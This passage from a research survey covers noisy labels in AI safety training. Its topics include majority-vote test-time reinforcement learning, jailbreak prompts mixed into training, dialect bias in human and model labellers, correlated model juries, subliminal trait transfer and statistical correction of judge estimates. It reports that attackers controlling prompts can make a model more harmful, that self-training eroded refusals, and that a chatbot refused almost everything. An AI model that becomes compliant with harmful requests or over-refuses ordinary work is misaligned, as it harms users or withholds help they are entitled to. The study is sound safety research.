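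He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same during training, its share of the model's answers approaches 100%. In their main experiment, a small Qwen model at first did as well as one trained on correct answers, but its accuracy then fell while its answers kept becoming more consistent. Better settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for the 600 steps tested, while training on 512 or more collapsed, possibly because a small set changes the model's general behaviour less.

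A model can also reach agreement without solving the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer because agreeing on 0 earned the reward. To prevent this, the paper's method compares the model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version, much as consistency training does for classifiers.

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems, which Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500 and learned to solve only 0.2% that it could not solve before, yet its average accuracy did not fall. Most of the gain came from answering more consistently on problems it could already solve.

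Lin and colleagues found that the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next is a warning sign that needs no gold labels. On these problems, 41.1% of the model's responses were correct while the majority answers were still changing, but only 3.3% were correct once those answers had settled. The model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2% when they reduced the rewards during the unstable phase, kept a small reward for common minority answers and skipped some updates on risky problems.

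### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

A vote can go wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because an unusual sample outvotes the answer it usually gives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *r*. The chance that a vote among *m* responses differs from the model's usual answer is at most

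e^(−2*m*(*r* − ½)²)

With *r* = 0.6, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 28% for 64 responses and 0.6% for 256, so adding responses almost eliminates the errors. With *r* = 0.4, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right, so increasing from 64 to 256 responses would make the wrong label nearly certain. The value of *r* can't be determined from the votes alone, because 60% of responses can agree whether the majority is right or wrong.

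The study's remedy therefore addresses only unlucky samples. It forms pairs of responses, one that agrees with the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks in that order, which tends to keep the update small. It also saves the responses to any prompt on which all samples agree, and trains on them again if a later majority contradicts them.

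Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, none of them about harm. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 cases. By the published scores, these were 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Some gains were large. On one set of mathematics questions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 53.6% to 46.0% with TTRL but rose to 64.7% with the new method. In one of the collapses, a smaller Qwen model's answers came to agree almost completely, but nearly all its pseudo-labels stayed wrong and its accuracy dropped to zero.

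### Harmful prompts among the mathematics problems

A deployed model that kept learning from its users' prompts would also encounter harmful ones. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) simulated this with five small instruction-tuned models. They ran TTRL on a mixture of competition mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, with six jailbreaks for every ten problems. They then used a version of Llama Guard to measure how often each model complied with other jailbreaks from the same collection.

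| Harmful compliance, before → after | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Models that mostly refused became safer, and the larger Qwen model, which mostly complied with the third collection, became more harmful. The smaller Qwen model also complied with most of that collection, but its compliance fell to zero.

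This exception may be due to how the software extracts labels. It was built for mathematics, and for these prompts it takes the last token of a response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry", while harmful answers end in many different ways. At 74% compliance, about 47 of 64 responses comply and 17 refuse. If 12 refusals share a last token and no more than five harmful answers share one, the refusals' token wins the vote, even though a vote on whether to refuse or comply would have favored compliance 47 to 17.

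Much of the safety improvement may therefore depend on a technical detail unrelated to harm. In preliminary tests, a different extraction rule strengthened the effect, but not consistently across models and collections. Khattar and colleagues also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

The models also lost mathematical ability. Compared with TTRL on mathematics alone, adding jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 14 percentage points, even though Khattar and colleagues extended training from 250 to 350 steps so that the models saw as many mathematics problems as before. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 22.0% to 31.5% without jailbreaks but ended between 18.1% and 21.7% with them. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero in one case. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases for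 many different problems, such as "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0".

When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks, all five models complied more often with JailbreakV-28k prompts.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After training with ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% | 25% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% | 22% |
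| Llama, 3 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 3% |

Their explanation is that training rewards the models for following instructions, which also makes them more willing to follow harmful ones. Nearly all responses to a harmless instruction comply with it, so the reward goes to compliance whichever ending wins the vote. Mathematical accuracy was again lower than with TTRL on mathematics alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

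Someone who controls part of the prompt stream can also exploit majority-vote training to make a model more harmful. Rewarding only numerical answers blocked the effect of ordinary jailbreaks in one test, but it did not stop deliberate abuse.

### Checking the votes with a tool

Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote, and in mathematics a computer can supply some of it. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model translate each response's reasoning into a short program and run it. If the program's result matched the response's answer, the response got more than one vote, typically five.

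Suppose 40 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer and 24 give the right one. If the check confirms two of the wrong responses and ten of the right ones, and each confirmed response counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 38 + 2 × 5 = 48 votes and the right one gets 14 + 10 × 5 = 64. The right answer becomes the pseudo-label, so training reinforces it.

The method did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics test. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with the method, compared with 15.8% when trained with TTRL. On logic puzzles, where a program can check whether a solution is consistent, TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while verified voting raised it to 78.5%.

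The checks don't have to be very reliable. A small verifier was correct on only about 73% of the Qwen model's responses, because it often mistranslated the reasoning, so giving confirmed responses more weight worked better than discarding all unconfirmed ones. A very weak verifier, however, could make the labels less stable than a plain majority vote would.

However, correct reasoning does not keep a model safe. In a training method called Absolute Zero, a model invents its own programming tasks and software checks the solutions by running them. According to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of requests in a test of risky code before this training and 0.6% after it. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with Absolute Zero and another self-training method. Over 500 steps, refusals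 of harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. By contrast, in Khattar and colleagues' tests, 250 steps of TTRL on mathematics alone changed compliance with harmful requests by no more than three points in 13 of 15 cases. The studies used different methods, models and lengths of training, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

### What could check a vote about harm

No calculation can show that a response is harmless. Developers can partly test for a few harms, for example by running a suspicious program in isolation to see whether it deletes files. For advice, threats or hate speech, the closest substitute for Liao and colleagues' verifier is probably a guard model.

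The 47 harmful responses and 17 refusals in the earlier example can be treated as votes for complying and for refusing. A guard model that judges 90% of each kind correctly would approve about 15 refusals and five harmful responses. If each approved response counts as five votes and each of the others as one, refusing wins by 77 votes to 67. But if the guard has a systematic weakness on this topic and approves 24 of the harmful responses, complying wins by 143 to 77.

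A guard model that approves every refusal also does not prevent over-refusal. When the Qwen Team rewarded a chatbot only for responses that its guard model classified as safe, the chatbot refused almost everything. A verifier for harm would therefore need to judge whether a refusal was justified, which depends on the operator's policy.

Liu and colleagues propose preserving the model's existing safety instead of judging its responses. They identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and add a training penalty for changing them. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward model, with little loss of ability. But the method can only protect safe behaviour the model already has, so the Qwen model that complied with 82% of the requests in one collection would need another source of labels to become safer.

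Human labels could supply that source for a small share of the prompts, such as those where the guard model and the majority disagree or where the majority answer has recently changed. As with Lovitt and colleagues' suicide-risk posts, checking only the disputed cases would miss mistakes that the guard model and the majority share, so people would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

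## Errors in human labels, and errors that machine labels pass on

Every method so far relies on human labels somewhere, if only to measure its results. A wrong test label lowers the score of a classifier that got the text right and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) argues that such errors are at least as harmful as errors in training labels, although most research on noisy labels has dealt with training.

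### Auditing labels without new ones

Checking a large dataset by hand is expensive. Civil Comments has about two million comments and seven kinds of label, so ten judgements for each label on each comment would cost about $2 million at 1.5 cents a judgement. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead estimated the errors from the labels themselves in 11 datasets, all built from public collections that developers use to make language models harmless.

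Their method assumes that texts with similar meanings belong to the same true class. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and software finds the two other texts whose numbers are closest. If the three labels differ, at least one must be wrong. Let *h* be the share of texts that are truly harmful, and let *a* and *b* again be the labels' error rates on harmful and harmless texts. If the errors are independent, the chances of finding "harmful" on one text, on two neighbours and on all three are

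one: *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*b*

two: *h*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *h*)*b*²

three: *h*(1 − *a*)³ + (1 − *h*)*b*³

With *h* = 20%, *a* = 30% and *b* = 5%, the three shares come to 18%, 10% and 6.87%. Perfect labels would make each share 20%. An analyst can solve for the three unknowns from these shares, provided that harmful texts get the harmful label more often than harmless ones do. Fu and colleagues recovered the accuracy of labelling functions from three votes in much the same way, and their method has the same weakness. If annotators mislabel a whole dialect, the labels of neighbouring texts will agree and look clean.

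The method then flags the labels that differ most from their neighbours' labels and replaces them. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on the original and the corrected labels. The table gives results on test items whose original and corrected labels agree, as F1 for Civil Comments and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong | BERT, original labels | BERT, corrected labels |
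|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Civil Comments, threats | 4.0% | 37.6% | 51.0% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 15.1% | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, red team | 12.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The average error rate across all 11 datasets is 6.16%, but much of the error in the two datasets with the highest rates comes from how Zhu and colleagues converted the data. They split each pair of conversations in Anthropic's harmlessness data and labelled one conversation harmless, even where both were harmful. They also cut the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label. Without these two datasets, the average is 4.5%.

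The noise rates behind these figures are doubtful too. For toxicity, the method estimated *b* at 29.7% and *a* at 22.7%. At those rates, at least 29.7% of comments would be labelled toxic, but only 14% are, so a single pair of rates cannot describe the dataset.

The method did worse in a manual check than in the table. In-house annotators reviewed 2,000 toxicity labels, half of which the method had flagged as errors, and disagreed with 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method finds 69% of errors (415 out of 604), but that figure holds only for a sample in which half the labels are flagged. The method flags under 5% of the full dataset, so by the annotators' standard about 20% of all labels would be wrong and the method would find a tenth of them. By the same standard, more than half of its corrections would replace a correct label with a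 wrong one.

Even so, BERT's F1 on these 2,000 comments rose from 47.3% to 53.9% with the corrected training labels. About 90% of the sampled corrections changed "harmless" to "toxic", so the retrained classifier may simply flag more comments as toxic. The audit is more useful for choosing which labels people should recheck, since the labels it flagged were wrong about twice as often as the rest.

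### Mistakes and disagreements

Some of these errors are clear mistakes. In BeaverTails, an annotator labeled a reply unsafe even though it told the user they could not legally hack Amazon to get free books. Other cases are a matter of opinion, such as whether a comment that calls an analogy "silly and flawed" is toxic. Civil Comments records the fraction of raters who found a comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.3. A comment that four in ten raters found toxic therefore counts as toxic, but an annotator who disagrees has not made a mistake. Such disagreement probably explains much of the 20%.

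Adding annotators helps correct accidental errors. If each annotator accidentally mislabels 10% of texts, independently of the others, the majority label from five annotators is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if 40% of people consider a text harmful, five randomly chosen annotators will return a "harmful" majority 32% of the time, and adding more annotators only gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is split. For such a text, the fraction of "harmful" votes is more informative than either label.

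Annotators' labels also depend on which question they are asked. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether tweets were offensive to them and whether they could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, workers answered yes to the first question 26.9% of the time and to the second 42.5% of the time. Pairs of workers agreed about three-quarters of the time on both questions. A developer who uses an existing dataset therefore also adopts its makers' choice of question.

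### Dialect as a false sign of harm

Sap and colleagues mainly studied a systematic error in the labels of tweets written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans that has its own grammar and vocabulary. Some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary in the dialect. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared the estimate with the human labels. In about 25,000 tweets collected with a list of hate speech terms, the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the tweets collected by Founta and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the label "abusive".

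Classifiers learned the association. One trained on the first set flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not called offensive, but 9.0% of such tweets in the English typical of white users. For a classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy hid the problem, since the first classifier was right on 94.3% of the African American English tweets and 87.5% of the others. This was probably because annotators had labeled most of the former offensive, so flagging nearly all of them counted as correct.

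The dialect estimate is only a rough guide to a tweet author's race, so Sap and colleagues also tested the classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their race. The classifiers labelled tweets by African American users offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a related error affecting another group, in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

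Part of the bias comes from what annotators know. The share of workers who thought a tweet could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed to the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Language models that label text show the same bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 20 messages in two versions with the same content, one of them in African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was nine percentage points. All 19 labelled it angry more often. Twenty constructed messages are a small sample, but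 the agreement among models from nine organisations suggests that switching models will not reliably solve the problem. Törnberg adds that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small human-labelled sample, is unlikely to reveal the bias.

Dialect can also make filters flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts that GPT-5.4 had translated into five dialects. One filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error, catching 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard American English and 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English. Random typing errors that changed the prompts' numerical representation by the same amount did not have the same effect, so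 the filters were reacting to the dialects and not to unusual text in general.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found errors of this kind in reward models. They tested 17 reward models on existing comparisons, both in the original English and after a rule-based translation into African American English. Accuracy fell by four points on average with the translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that gave a PIN higher in African American English.

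The artificial translations may exaggerate the bias. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the standard version of the translated responses, but on pairs that included genuine African American English, 11 of the 17 tended to score the African American English text higher. However, those texts had no prompt, and developers normally use reward models to score responses to prompts.

Errors can build up from one stage of training to the next. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English from pretraining text. The dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A model trained on that text has little chance to learn what the dialect's expressions mean, and may then be used to label the next dataset. More balanced data can help. When Kim and colleagues retrained one filter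 with equal shares of standard English and the five dialects, without increasing the total amount of data, the gap disappeared.

### Why a jury of models has few independent votes

Like a set of labelling functions, a jury of models adds little if its members make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor test of this, because accurate judges agree often anyway. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 94%, a measure of similarity beyond chance is

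(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes.

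Model judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine judges they used to grade the answers of 39 other models, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

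In weak-to-strong training, however, differences between the models are useful. Across 12 teacher-student pairs, the student gained most on tasks where its errors least resembled the teacher's. Of the items that the teacher got right and a strong model trained on gold labels got wrong, the student got 42% right. The gold-trained model's score, which serves as the "ceiling" in the formula for the performance gap recovered, is therefore not a true maximum. All these results are correlations from standard benchmarks, so they do not prove that similarity causes the effects, or that judgements of harm follow the same pattern.

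The loss in a jury can be calculated. If each judge's errors have variance *v* and any two judges' errors have correlation *ρ*, the average error of *k* judges has variance *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]/*k*. A smaller panel of fully independent judges would achieve the same variance with

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. A jury of three, the size used for Aegis 2.0, would have about 1.7 effective votes at the same correlation.

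Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel was right about 94% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the calculation used the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

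In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, a jury of 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every judge on its own. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the jury. Neither study concerned harm. Törnberg's results suggest that a jury labeling harm would share at least the bias against African American English, and its members' agreement would then make the wrong labels look more certain.

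### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An audit of labels catches a bad example only if it looks wrong to the person reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where it does not, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, for example, and then continues sequences of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining outputs sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no example mentions animals.

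In the basic experiment, the teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher has the extra instruction. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models. A developer who has a model label or write its own training data is therefore more exposed to this effect than one who uses an unrelated model for the same work.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect to be fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original model fixed. The trait passed best when the added set was of intermediate size, and the best size differed from one animal to another. The effect disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. One student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its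 answers when tested with the same instructions used in training, but in at most 13% when tested with none. Before training, the figure was 9%.

It is unclear whether this explanation covers commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues studied only models with public weights. Their experiments also concerned preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, so they do not show how often a harmful trait would spread through the labels or synthetic texts used in safety training.

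### Measuring harm with a small human sample

If a judge's errors are systematic, applying it to more text gives a more precise measurement of the wrong number. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct such a measurement with a small human-labelled sample. For the share of harmful responses, the corrected estimate is

judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

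Suppose a model judge flags 4% of 10,000 chatbot responses. On another 500 random responses, the judge also flags 4%, while people flag 6%. The judge's rate is evidently two percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 4% + (6% − 4%) = 6%.

The 500 human labels alone would also have given 6%. What the judge can add is precision. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

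1.96 × √(*V*_d / *n* + *V*_j / *N*)

where *V*_d is the variance of the difference between the human and the judge's label on the same response, *V*_j is the variance of the judge's labels, *n* is 500 and *N* is 10,000. The first term usually dominates, so the benefit depends on how often the judge and the people flag the same responses. In the sample, the judge flagged 20 responses and people flagged 30.

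| Method | Responses flagged by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 6% ± 2.1 points |
| Corrected judge | 20 | 6% ± 1.3 points |
| Corrected judge | 10 | 6% ± 2.2 points |
| Corrected judge, weight of 0.44 | 10 | 6% ± 1.9 points |

In the second row, the judge makes 500 human labels as informative as about 1,300. In the third, it makes the estimate slightly worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight in both places where they appear. With the best weight, the variance is never greater than with human labels alone, because a weight of zero ignores the judge, but a poor judge still saves little human labeling. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no such correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half.

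In the basic version, the guarantee holds only if the labelled responses are a random sample of the same traffic and the judge has not learned from them. Labels collected only on disputed cases are not a random sample. The method also corrects the judge towards the human labels, so if annotators mark harmless African American English as offensive, the corrected estimate will include those errors. Finding a dialect gap requires a separate sample for each dialect, labelled by people who understand it.

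*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It uses the human sample to estimate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, then calculates how many flags to expect at the limit, allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. This method generally has less statistical power than prediction-powered inference, but it shows what kind of mistake the judge makes. The precision of the recall estimate depends on how many harmful responses people have labelled. With 30 harmful responses and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. To find 30, people would have to read about 500 responses at a failure rate of 6%, or about 60,000 at 0.05%, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

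Prediction-powered inference has the same difficulty with rare harms. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none. If it contains none and the judge flags none, the human and machine labels match, the correction is zero, and the formula gives a narrow interval around whatever rate the judge's labels imply.

Measuring a harmful-message rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 192,000 human labels without a judge. A judge that caught 80% of the harmful messages and flagged no harmless ones would reduce this to about 38,000, assuming it had also labelled millions of other messages. If it also flagged one harmless message in 1,000, the unweighted method would need about 420,000 human labels, more than without a judge.
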